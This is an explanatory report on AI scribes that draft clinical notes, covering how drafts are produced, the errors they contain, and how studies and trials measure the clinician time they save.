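# AI-drafted clinical notes: clinician time per visit and the quality of the record

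## How AI drafts a clinical note and what the clinician still has to do

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes the conversation and drafts the clinical note that the clinician would otherwise write. Vendors and hospitals also call it an ambient scribe because it runs in the background while the clinician and patient talk. KFF Health News reports that nearly a third of US physician practices use one, and that the health system Kaiser Permanente provides one to more than 25,000 doctors, pharmacists and other clinicians. Health systems buy AI scribes mainly to save clinicians' time. Other AI tools check notes that clinicians write themselves for mistakes.

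### What the note is for, and why it takes so long

A clinical note records what the patient reported during a visit, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. Many notes still follow the SOAP order (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which the physician Lawrence Weed introduced in 1968. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra) describes four uses for the note: reminding clinicians of their reasoning, informing colleagues who see the patient later, serving as the legal and billing record, and explaining the illness to patients, many of whom can now read their notes online. For legal and billing purposes, an undocumented act might as well not have happened. An error in the note can therefore cause several kinds of harm, such as a wrong prescription at the next visit or a bill for an examination that never took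 place.

Chen and colleagues argue that the burden of charting comes more from this growth in purposes than from writing itself. Clinicians now write in an electronic health record (EHR) that logs their activity, so the hours are easy to measure. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024) analyzed the logs of 200,081 US physicians. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, the physicians averaged 5.8 hours of active work in the EHR, including 2.3 hours on documentation. About 42% of the EHR time fell outside clinic hours. Documentation time varied widely among physicians, with a standard deviation of 1.8 hours.

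Clinicians do much of their documentation after the patient has left. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) observed 23 clinicians at US veterans' clinics through a shared screen. In-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, including 3.3 minutes of documentation. The clinicians saw five or six patients in each four-hour session, so they spent roughly 20 minutes per session on documentation during visits. They spent another 34 minutes on it between visits. An AI tool could therefore save considerable documentation time without changing the length of a visit.

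In January 2021, US regulators tried to reduce documentation work by no longer requiring the history, physical examination and review of symptoms to set a visit's billing level. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* cites large studies of EHR logs that found only small reductions in documentation time after the change. The other approach was to have someone else write the notes, and clinics hired human scribes for this well before they had software that could do it.

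### One visit, from consent to signature

The clinician first needs the patient's consent. In Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025), Dina Capalongo, an internist at Penn, explains the scribe to her patients and asks whether they mind. Most agree, and she starts recording in an app on her phone. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* names disclosure, comprehension, voluntary choice and authorization as the core elements of informed consent. Under time pressure, some doctors ask only whether they may use a tool to help with notes and never mention an audio recording, according to The Star's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026).

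The record can go wrong even at this point. A proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego alleges that its clinics recorded patients without asking, and that the scribe then wrote in the chart that the patient had consented. KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025) describes the complaint. Sharp declined to comment. TechTarget reported a similar suit in April 2026 against two other Californian health systems. These are allegations, but an evaluator can easily check a draft for a stock sentence about consent that nobody spoke.

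Patients may also refuse the AI scribe or change their minds during the visit. The University of Calgary (2026) supplies standard wording for the note in both cases. Refusals make a scribe's effect harder to measure, because the visits with an AI draft are then a selected group, which probably includes fewer of the most sensitive conversations.

The draft note depends on what the recording captures. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces the process stage by stage and identifies the recording as the first source of omissions. The audio misses whatever the clinician sees or thinks but doesn't say, such as a rash, a limp or a choice between two diagnoses. Capalongo now explains parts of the examination aloud. Noise and overlapping voices, which are common in some clinics, cause further omissions. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya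 and colleagues, 2026) describes crowded outpatient departments where a consultation averages around two minutes, relatives speak on the patient's behalf and staff interrupt.

Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript, and diarization labels who said what. Speech recognition can get words wrong, which is most dangerous in a drug name or a dose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. In one note the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine. The names sound alike, so speech recognition is the likely source. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that Healthwatch England found wrong drug names and diagnoses in the output of scribes in real use. Diarization can attribute words to the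 wrong speaker, which turns a doctor's question ("any chest pain?") into a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite research in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients.

Transcript errors can compound in the note, as Jaiswal and colleagues write, but they don't always. In a simulation by Anderson and colleagues, which Kuhn summarizes, about a fifth of transcript errors reached the note. An evaluator therefore can't tell how many errors are in the notes by counting those in the transcripts.

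A large language model writes the draft from the transcript and instructions about format, such as the SOAP order. The model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation. Nearly all of the six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* produced a note for a 15-minute visit in about a minute.

An AI can draft a faulty note even from a perfect transcript. An omission is something said or done in the visit that the note leaves out, and a fabrication is something in the note that never happened. Fox and colleagues gave one of the three products they tested the written transcript instead of the audio, so mishearing cannot explain its mistakes. It omitted a diagnosis of gastroenteritis that the clinician had told the patient. It also recorded a thumb splint as applied, although the clinician had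 immediately taken back the idea and chosen a wrist brace. Drafts from another product recorded an ECG as performed that day when reception had yet to arrange it, and reported a physical examination for a telephone consultation.

Some errors arise when a problem with the recording leads to a mistake in the draft. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and the software filled the gap by stating an aspirin allergy. This could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

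### From draft note to signed note

The AI's unedited text is the draft note. The clinician reads, corrects and approves it, and the approved text is the signed note. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* describes a workflow in which clinicians did this after the visit, with both the EHR and the vendor's web portal open.

Reviewing the draft takes effort. Kuhn asks clinicians to confirm that key information is present and attributed to the right speaker, that statements corrected during the visit appear in their final form, and that everything in the draft is supported by the visit. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications because the clinician has to remember what is missing from the draft. Clinicians also edit for length, order and tone, so the number of edits is a poor measure of the number of errors.

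Errors can survive the clinician's review, and a hurried clinician can add new ones while editing. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, warns that people under time pressure review less closely when a draft looks good enough, and that clinicians then copy the remaining errors into later notes. Tests of drafts alone cannot show how often this happens. No clinician edited or signed the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, so their findings describe what a reviewer would have to catch.

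The clinician's last step is to sign the note. According to *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements*, from CMS, the agency that runs US public insurance for older people, the signature shows that the clinician knows and approves the entry, and Medicare may deny a claim without it. A version dated July 2025 states that the clinician must also sign records transcribed by AI, as LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reported. Clinicians are therefore responsible for what they sign. Whether a vendor shares the liability for a harmful error is an open legal issue, according to Topaz and colleagues.

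Recordings of visits are kept only for a limited time. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Without the recording, nobody can establish what the note left out. An evaluator who wants to count omissions therefore has to arrange before the first visit for the audio, the draft and the signed note to be kept together.

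### Tools that draft and tools that check

A checking tool, such as AI Consult, reverses the roles. The clinician writes the note, the software comments on it (pointing out a missing finding, say, or a treatment that does not fit the diagnosis), and the clinician decides whether to change anything. Most errors in these notes start with the clinician, and new ones enter when the clinician accepts a bad comment. If the software receives only the typed note, it cannot detect that the clinician left out an allergy the patient mentioned.

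Drafting tools and checking tools should be judged differently on time. Developers build drafting tools to save time, so a scribe that adds a minute to each visit has failed at its main purpose. A checking tool gives the clinician comments to read on top of the usual writing, so some extra time is expected, but the tool has to prevent enough errors to justify it.

### Two questions, and the terms for answering them

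Time saved by AI drafting has to be judged together with whether the signed note is as good as the one the clinician would have written without the tool. A clinician who signs every draft unread saves the most time but leaves every error in the record. Ordinary human notes, the standard for comparison, are themselves far from complete. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation never reached the record.

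Studies of these questions make the comparison in different ways. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Lukac and colleagues, whose trial Kuhn summarizes, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither. A before-and-after study compares the same clinicians before and after they start using the tool, so the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change among clinicians without the tool from the change among those who adopted it. If adopters' time per note falls from 6 minutes to 5 while everyone else's falls from 6 to 5.6, the estimated saving is 0.6 minutes per note, assuming that both groups' times would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

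Intention-to-treat analysis counts each clinician in a trial in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. This matters because clinicians use the tool in only some visits. In a pilot by Ma and colleagues, also in Kuhn's summary, 45 physicians used their scribe in 9,629 of 17,428 visits, or 55%. If a tool saved two minutes in each visit where a physician used it, the average saving across all visits at that rate would be 1.1 minutes.

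The remaining terms describe results. The median is the middle value when all values are put in order, and a few extreme values barely change it. Fox and colleagues found a mean of 1.09 verified failures per note but a median of 0, because more than two-thirds of the notes had none and one had 18. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6%. The odds of an event are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If 10 of 100 notes contain an error with a tool and 20 of 100 without it, the odds ratio is 10/90 divided by 20/80, or 0.44. The ratio of risks is 0.50, so reading an odds ratio as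 a ratio of risks overstates the benefit when errors are common.

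## How to measure a clinician's time

Studies of AI scribes measure time in at least seven ways, and a tool can shorten one of these times and leave another unchanged. The measures differ in when the clock starts and stops, and whether it keeps running while the clinician does something else.

### Seven clocks on one visit

Suppose a doctor has a 2:00 pm appointment, and her last appointment of the day ends at 5:00 pm. She opens the patient's chart at 1:56 and reads for four minutes. The patient comes in at 2:00 and leaves at 2:15. During the visit, the doctor spends two minutes typing the note and three on orders and test results. She types for three more minutes after the patient leaves, then calls in the next patient. At 8:00 pm she reopens the note at home, works on it for six minutes and signs it.

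| Measure | What the clock covers | This visit |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation duration | From the patient entering the room to the patient leaving | 15 min |
| Attending time | Between two time stamps in the record system, here chart opening and the patient's departure | 19 min |
| Time in notes | All active time in the note-writing part of the EHR | 11 min |
| Total EHR time | All active time anywhere in the EHR | 18 min |
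| After-hours time | Active EHR time outside scheduled clinic hours | 6 min |
| Time to close the visit | From the patient's departure to the signature | 5 h 51 min |
| Full cycle time | All the clinician's time on this patient, from preparation to finished note | 28 min |

If an AI scribe lets the doctor spend two minutes finishing the note before she calls the next patient, instead of six minutes in the evening, she saves four minutes of work. Her time in notes falls from 11 minutes to 7, and her after-hours time falls from 6 minutes to zero. The time to close the visit drops from almost six hours to five minutes, because it measures delay as well as work. The consultation still lasts 15 minutes, but an observer who follows her only in the clinic would see the cycle grow from 22 minutes to 24.

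The same term can also refer to different measures of time. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) timed consultations at a Singapore hospital and defined documentation time as all the time the clinician spent using the computer before, during and immediately after the visit. By that definition, the doctor in the invented example spends 12 minutes on documentation before the evening, although she types in the note for only five of them.

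Attending time depends on which time stamps the record system uses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the study of the checking tool AI Consult at a chain of clinics in Nairobi, took it from the clinics' record data. The median was 16.43 minutes with the tool and 13.01 without it. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient went to collect medicines, and the clinics coached them to write during the visit so that the tool's comments would come in time. Such a shift can change attending time without changing the amount of work. If the invented doctor did all her typing before the patient left, her attending time would rise from 19 minutes to 28. If the clock ran until she signed the note, her time would instead fall from over six hours to 28 minutes. An evaluator should find out which two events the system uses.

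After-hours time has even more definitions. Holmgren and colleagues, whose national figures appear in the previous section, used data from Epic, a large US vendor of EHR software. They explain that Epic's clinic hours run from 30 minutes before the day's first appointment to 30 minutes after the last. They count all other EHR work, including work on days without appointments, as "work outside of work". Epic also reports "pajama time", which *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics* defines as 5:30 pm to 7:00 am plus weekends. A doctor who catches up on notes at 10 am on a Tuesday without clinic adds to "work outside of work" but not to "pajama time". She may be doing it in paid time that her employer sets aside for paperwork, which Epic's scheduling data don't show.

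### Event logs

Most time data come from EHR event logs, which record each user action, such as opening a note or placing an order, with a time stamp. Logs are inexpensive to collect and cover every clinician who uses the EHR. However, researchers have to decide which activity each action belongs to, and whether the clinician was working during the gaps between actions, before they can calculate durations from the time stamps.

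*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on event logs and found very different rules for handling gaps between recorded actions. The vendor Epic stops counting after five seconds without a click, keystroke or mouse movement. Cerner, another vendor, counts the time between actions less than 45 seconds apart, and also any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who processed the logs themselves chose cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes. Of the 58 studies that reported active EHR time, only 34 described their rule or cited an article that did.

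The choice of inactivity cut-off matters most when a clinician is reading. If a clinician reads a specialist's letter for 40 seconds without touching the mouse, Epic's rule counts five seconds at most and Cerner's counts all 40. A five-minute cut-off, like the one in *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents*, counts all 40 seconds too, but it would also count a four-minute chat in the corridor.

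This is a particular problem for AI scribes because they replace typing with reading. A five-second inactivity cut-off captures nearly all of the time a clinician spends typing a note but may miss much of the time she spends checking a draft. Suppose she used to type for six minutes and now reads and corrects for four, of which the log captures two and a half. The log then shows a saving of three and a half minutes, when she saved two. Scrolling counts as activity, so the log's error may be smaller than this. An evaluator can measure it by timing some clinicians while they review drafts.

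Other measures instead overstate the work. Tan and colleagues warn that time stamps showing how long a note was open include time when the clinician was doing something else. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* acknowledges that its data could not separate active use of the EHR from time when it was merely open during a conversation with the patient. The data also could not separate clinic work from work on hospital wards. The paper's measures therefore included time that a scribe in the clinic had little chance of reducing.

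Logs also miss work outside the EHR, such as phone calls and handwritten notes. With AI scribes, the missed work can include part of the documentation. The Singapore clinicians' scribe was not connected to the EHR, so they reviewed the draft in a separate application and then transferred it by hand. An EHR log would have recorded the transfer and perhaps some final edits, but not the earlier review. Evaluators should check where clinicians edit their drafts before relying on a log.

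### Observers with a stopwatch

A trained observer can tell reading from idleness and can see work done on paper or in other software. *Ambient scribe in general practice* used continuous outside observation and calls it the gold standard for measuring time. Observers still need clear rules for timing. Tan and colleagues trained five observers together on mock consultations until they agreed on when to start and stop each clock. Each observer then followed the same clinicians with and without the scribe, so personal timing habits affected both sides of the comparison.

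Observation is expensive, and the five observers covered only nine clinicians and 169 consultations. An observer in the room also knows whether the clinician is using the scribe, and clinicians may work differently when they are being timed. The biggest gap is evening work, which Tan and colleagues dealt with by requiring clinicians to finish each note during the consultation or straight afterwards. This lets observers time the full cycle, but it removes the after-hours work that many clinics hope a scribe will reduce.

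Combining observation with event logs solves much of this. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* used observers during emergency physicians' shifts and event logs for up to 48 hours afterwards, or until the next shift if that came sooner. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review of the field, found only two studies that combined several ways of collecting time data.

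Leaving out work done after hours can change the measured time saving. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, used the logs of a Californian emergency department to measure documentation time during and after the shift separately. Visits with the scribe took 72.6 seconds less documentation during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it. The net saving was about 64 seconds per visit, so measuring only the time during the shift would have overstated it by roughly a seventh.

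### Do the logs agree with the observers?

Only eight of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed reported any validation of their measures. Most of the eight compared their measures with self-reports, location tracking or contact tracing, and one used screen recordings. None compared a log with observations made in the room. Another article mentioned that Cerner's measures had been compared with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but the results were still unpublished at the time of the review.

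*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compares observed times with logged times for 101 visits. The median difference was 0.2 minutes for the physician's log-in and −0.1 minutes for log-off. But the standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.9 minutes, so the two times for a single visit could easily differ by a minute or two. Observer error may explain some of this variation, since the observers recorded the log-in and log-off in only about three-quarters of the visits, while the log included them for every visit.

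If the two differences are independent, a visit length calculated from the log has an error with a standard deviation of about 2.4 minutes (the square root of 1.5² + 1.9²). Over 400 visits, this random error shifts the average by only about seven seconds. It matters much more when an evaluator groups individual visits by length, because it will put many of them in the wrong group.

These results support using logs to determine when things happened, but they don't show that a five-second cut-off correctly measures the amount of work. Most published reductions in time spent in notes depend on a similar rule.

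### Minutes per what?

A saving in minutes also needs a denominator. Rule and colleagues found 31 studies that divided EHR time by days, 12 that divided it by appointments and 9 by patients, and they counted 11 other denominators. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes one study in which documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter and another in which it fell from 90.1 to 70.3 minutes per day. If the clinicians in the second study saw 20 patients a day, they saved about one minute per patient, although the raw figures make their saving look 40 times as large as the first.

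Time per note is easy to calculate, but one visit can produce several notes, and a phone call can also produce a note. If a tool leads clinicians to write many extra short notes, the average time per note falls while the total time spent on notes rises.

Time per appointment is closest to what most readers want to know, but it overstates the time when the system counts a clinician's work on a visit and not the visit itself. *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners* avoided the measure for this reason. Epic counts a nurse practitioner's visits only if she sees the patient independently, but it counts her EHR time for all visits. If she sees ten patients alone and ten with a physician, and spends 100 minutes on notes for all twenty, the result is ten minutes per visit instead of five.

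Time per eight scheduled hours allows comparisons between part-time and full-time clinicians. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* uses it for total EHR time, documentation and work outside scheduled hours. The calculation for documentation is:

time in notes per 8 scheduled hours = 8 × (hours in notes ÷ hours of scheduled patient time)

A doctor with 12 scheduled hours a week who spends 3.45 hours on notes scores 2.3 hours per eight scheduled hours. The time in notes includes evenings and days off, but the scheduled hours include only time booked for patients. The measure also depends on how busy the clinic is. Documenting 20 visits at eight minutes each takes 160 minutes. If a scribe cuts the time to seven and a half minutes per visit and the clinic adds two visits, the total rises to 165 minutes, even though each note takes less time.

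Converting between the last two measures requires the number of appointments per scheduled hour, which *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity* uses as a measure of how intensely physicians work:

minutes per visit = minutes per 8 scheduled hours ÷ (8 × appointments per scheduled hour)

Rule and colleagues ask researchers to publish conversion factors of this kind with their results.

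### How 16 minutes a day became 16 minutes a visit

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, compared clinicians with and without AI scribes at five US academic centers. For every eight scheduled patient hours, adopting a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes of total EHR time. In May the news site 2 Minute Medicine reported both figures as reductions per encounter instead, with "16 minutes per encounter" in its headline.

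At 20 visits per eight scheduled hours, 16 minutes spread over those hours is 48 seconds per visit. The saving in total EHR time is 40 seconds per visit. The headline figure of 16 minutes was 20 times too large as a per-visit figure.

A reader could have caught the mistake from the paper's baseline. Before they had the scribe, the adopters spent 2.68 hours (161 minutes) on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Over 20 visits, that is about eight minutes per visit, so the scribe could not have saved 16 minutes per visit.

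The 20 visits are an assumption. Clinicians in the study averaged about 20 visits per week, and many probably had far fewer than 40 scheduled hours. If clinicians saw 10 to 12 patients in eight hours, as in the veterans' clinics in the previous section, the saving would be 80 to 96 seconds per visit, and no plausible pace would bring it near 16 minutes.

The mistake is easy to make because the paper's box of key points gives both savings in minutes with no denominator. The figure of eight hours of booked patients appears elsewhere. Even *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, one of the participating institutions, calls them "daily" reductions. That is correct only for a clinician with eight hours of booked patients a day. A clinician with a single four-hour session would save about eight minutes of documentation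 that day. NEJM Clinician correctly converted the result to about two fewer minutes of total EHR time per hour of clinical care, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) kept the original denominator.

Scaling a per-visit saving up to a whole shift can mislead. Preiksaitis and colleagues convert their 72.6 seconds per visit into about 24 minutes per shift, assuming the physician uses the scribe for all 20 patients. But physicians in their study used it in only 18.2% of visits. At that rate, the average saving over 20 visits is about four and a half minutes.

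### Long evenings and short averages

Most notes take a few minutes and a few take very long, so time data are skewed to the right. Suppose five notes take 3, 4, 4, 5 and 24 minutes. The mean is 8 minutes, although four of the five notes took 5 minutes or less, and the median is 4. In the emergency department data, visits without a scribe had a mean documentation time of 254 seconds and a median of 215. After-hours work is usually more skewed. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* reports a mean of 38.2 minutes for off-hours EHR work before the scribe, with a standard deviation of 42.0. Because times can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some clinicians were far above the mean.

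In a small study, one or two such clinicians can decide the result. Haimovich and Fazel point out that the after-hours finding in a randomized trial with 66 practitioners was sensitive to extreme observations. Using medians reduces this problem, as does taking logarithms, which makes very long times less influential and turns differences into ratios. If the average natural logarithm of time in notes falls by 0.105, the typical time has fallen by about 10%, whether a clinician started from three minutes or from ten.

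Medians and logarithms both have drawbacks. A hospital that wants to know how many hours it will save needs the mean, because multiplying the median by the number of visits doesn't give the total. Medians can also hide a real change. In the emergency department, the median documentation time after the shift was zero with and without the scribe, so the extra 9.1 seconds only appeared in the mean. Logarithms don't work for zeros. A sensible analysis reports both the mean and the median and checks whether the conclusion holds under a different model. Preiksaitis and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis with logarithms and with a model designed for skewed data.

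### A checklist for any claim of minutes saved

1. When does the clock start and stop, and does it include evening work?
2. Did the minutes come from an observer or a log? If from a log, what was the idle cut-off, and did clinicians edit drafts somewhere the log can't see?
3. Is the saving per note, per visit, per day or per eight scheduled hours? If the summary doesn't give the denominator, look in the methods.
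4. How long did the task take before? A saving larger than that is a reporting error.
5. Does the figure cover all visits, or only those in which the clinician used the tool?
6. Did total EHR time fall too, or only time in notes?
7. Is it a mean or a median, and would the result hold without the few longest times?

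## Does an AI draft cut the time spent on notes?

An AI draft usually cuts the time spent on notes by half a minute to two minutes per visit. In three of the main comparisons, clinicians with an AI scribe spent roughly 10% to 16% less time on notes than clinicians without one. A fourth comparison, which tested a widely used Microsoft product, found no clear reduction.

### Five minutes per visit, and the early cohorts

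Microsoft advertised its DAX Copilot scribe with "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average". *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares that claim with later trials. In a UCLA trial, physicians spent about four and a half minutes writing the average note before they had a scribe, so they couldn't have saved five minutes on it. Microsoft may have counted other work around the visit, but a buyer would need to know which work.

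Clinicians' own impressions are not much more reliable. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer summarizes, 86.5% believed their documentation time had fallen, but overall this belief was not associated with the measured change.

The early cohorts mostly found savings of less than a minute. Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, reviewed six studies published up to 2024. In the largest, with 3,442 physicians, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per encounter. Non-users in the same organization went from 5.0 to 4.7, so the scribe can account for only about 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, of the drop. A smaller study in the review found a saving of 1.8 minutes per visit, but only among 19 clinicians who used the scribe in more than 60% of their visits.

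### What the randomized trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the UCLA trial by Lukac and colleagues, which randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran from November 2024 to early January 2025. The assignment balanced the three groups on time per note, burnout scores and number of clinic days.

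Nabla users' time in notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX the estimate was a 1.7% reduction, and the interval ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. The DAX result is therefore compatible with a saving about as large as Nabla's and also with a small increase in time. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also reports a direct comparison, in which Nabla users saved 7.8% more than DAX users (interval 0.1% to 15.5%), so the evidence that Nabla was faster is fairly thin.

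UCLA Health's press release *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49, and by 18 seconds in the control group, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4. Physicians without a scribe achieved almost half the reduction seen with Nabla, so a before-and-after study of Nabla users alone would have overstated the scribe's effect. The press release wrongly describes the reduction with Nabla as 9.5% larger than the control group's. It was more than twice as large, and the 9.5% is the difference between the groups in how much their time per note changed.

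Physicians with the Nabla scribe used it in 29.5% of visits, and those with DAX used it in 33.5%. About 15% of the physicians who had a scribe never used it, according to Lobentanzer.

The researchers also asked physicians how often the drafts contained clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the average answers were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common problems, and physicians reported one mild adverse event. These answers rely on physicians' recollections rather than a count of errors, so they exclude any omissions the physicians overlooked.

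Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which every participant eventually got a scribe made by the company Abridge, starting at a randomly assigned time. The researchers could use the practitioners who were still waiting to estimate how much would have changed without the scribe. The 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, started in three waves over 24 weeks.

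Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent 0.36 fewer hours per day on notes with the scribe (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55), or about 22 minutes. These times are scaled to an eight-hour workday, so if a practitioner sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is about 65 seconds per visit.

Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the conversion also produced some implausibly extreme values. When they left out the top 0.5% of observations, the estimated saving in time in notes barely changed, at 0.34 hours. The estimated reduction in after-hours work fell from 0.50 hours per day with all the data to 0.19 without the top 3%, and the interval for the second estimate reached zero. The saving in time in notes is therefore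 much better established than the reduction in after-hours work.

The scribe drafted 38% of the 71,487 notes in the trial, but this figure understates uptake because practitioners wrote many of those notes before their wave had started. If the waves began after 6, 12 and 18 weeks, the tool was available for half of the practitioners' total time and would have drafted about 76% of the notes from that half. Afshar and Baumann give a median uptake of 71%, more than twice the uptake at UCLA.

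The trial's two main outcomes measured well-being. Practitioners' scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but the researchers did not count this as significant because they had split the usual 5% threshold between the two outcomes.

The time saved may not explain why clinicians report less burnout and a lower task load. At UCLA, burnout and task-load scores improved about as much with DAX, which saved little or no time, as with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the JAMA cohort study, says in the Mass General Brigham press release that the time savings are probably too small to account for the change in burnout. Clinicians may find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write a note from memory. They also knew when they had the scribe, and people who volunteered for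 a new tool may rate their work more favorably once they get it.

Afshar's team also scored 7,966 notes on the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scale for AI summaries. Average scores out of five ranged from 3.97 for synthesis to 4.99 for comprehensibility, with 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These scores can't support Consultant360's conclusion that time fell "without loss of note quality", because Afshar and Baumann give no matching scores for notes written without the scribe. They also list a language model as the judge for this scale, so the high scores are partly one AI system's ratings of another's output.

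### What the large cohorts found

Both trials were too small to show much about which clinicians save the most time. Rotenstein and colleagues used logs from 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centers, including 1,809 who adopted a scribe. They estimated that, per eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% CI 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall (95% CI 9.1 to 17.7), reductions of about 10% and 3%. The paper also gives 11.7% and 3.3% in one passage, but the lower figures match the adopters' starting times of 161 and 442 minutes.

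After-hours time did not clearly change, with an estimate of 3.1 fewer minutes and an interval from 6.8 fewer to 0.5 more. Adopters had 0.49 more visits a week, and the value of their billed visits rose by $167 a month at Medicare rates, before subtracting the cost of the scribe, which the study did not include. Some of the increase may also come from billing visits at a higher level, since a fuller note can justify a higher charge.

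This was not a randomized study. At four of the five centers, clinicians chose whether to adopt, and the estimate comes from a difference-in-differences analysis. The unadjusted averages show how much the non-adopters contribute to the result:

| Documentation per 8 scheduled hours | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.68 h | 2.57 h | −0.11 h |
| Non-adopters | 2.55 h | 2.66 h | +0.11 h |

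Documentation time fell by about seven minutes among clinicians who adopted a scribe and rose by about seven minutes among those who did not. Half of the unadjusted difference therefore comes from the increase among clinicians without a scribe, and that half counts as time saved only if adopters' time would otherwise have risen too. These averages are rough because the "after" period at each center began when its first clinician adopted a scribe, months before some of the others did.

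Two checks make that assumption more believable. In the months before adoption, the trends in the two groups mostly did not differ. The researchers also found similar savings when they compared adopters only with colleagues who would adopt later, who are probably more like them than clinicians who never adopt.

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found a larger relative saving in a smaller cohort. At the University of Chicago, 125 clinicians volunteered for a three-month pilot of Abridge's scribe in 2024. They spent 1.8 fewer minutes in notes per appointment than 478 colleagues without it, a 15.9% reduction (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 21.2%). Total EHR time fell by 8.5%, or 2.4 minutes. Appointment length, after-hours time and the number of appointments did not differ between the groups.

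The researchers weighted volunteers and non-volunteers to make the two groups more comparable. They estimated each clinician's probability of volunteering from characteristics such as sex, specialty, experience and previous time in notes. A volunteer with an estimated probability of 20% got a weight of 0.8, and a non-volunteer with the same probability got 0.2. The comparison therefore relies most on clinicians whose estimated probability was near 50%. After weighting, the groups matched closely on every measured characteristic. The researchers did not measure enthusiasm for new software, which they acknowledge could still bias the result.

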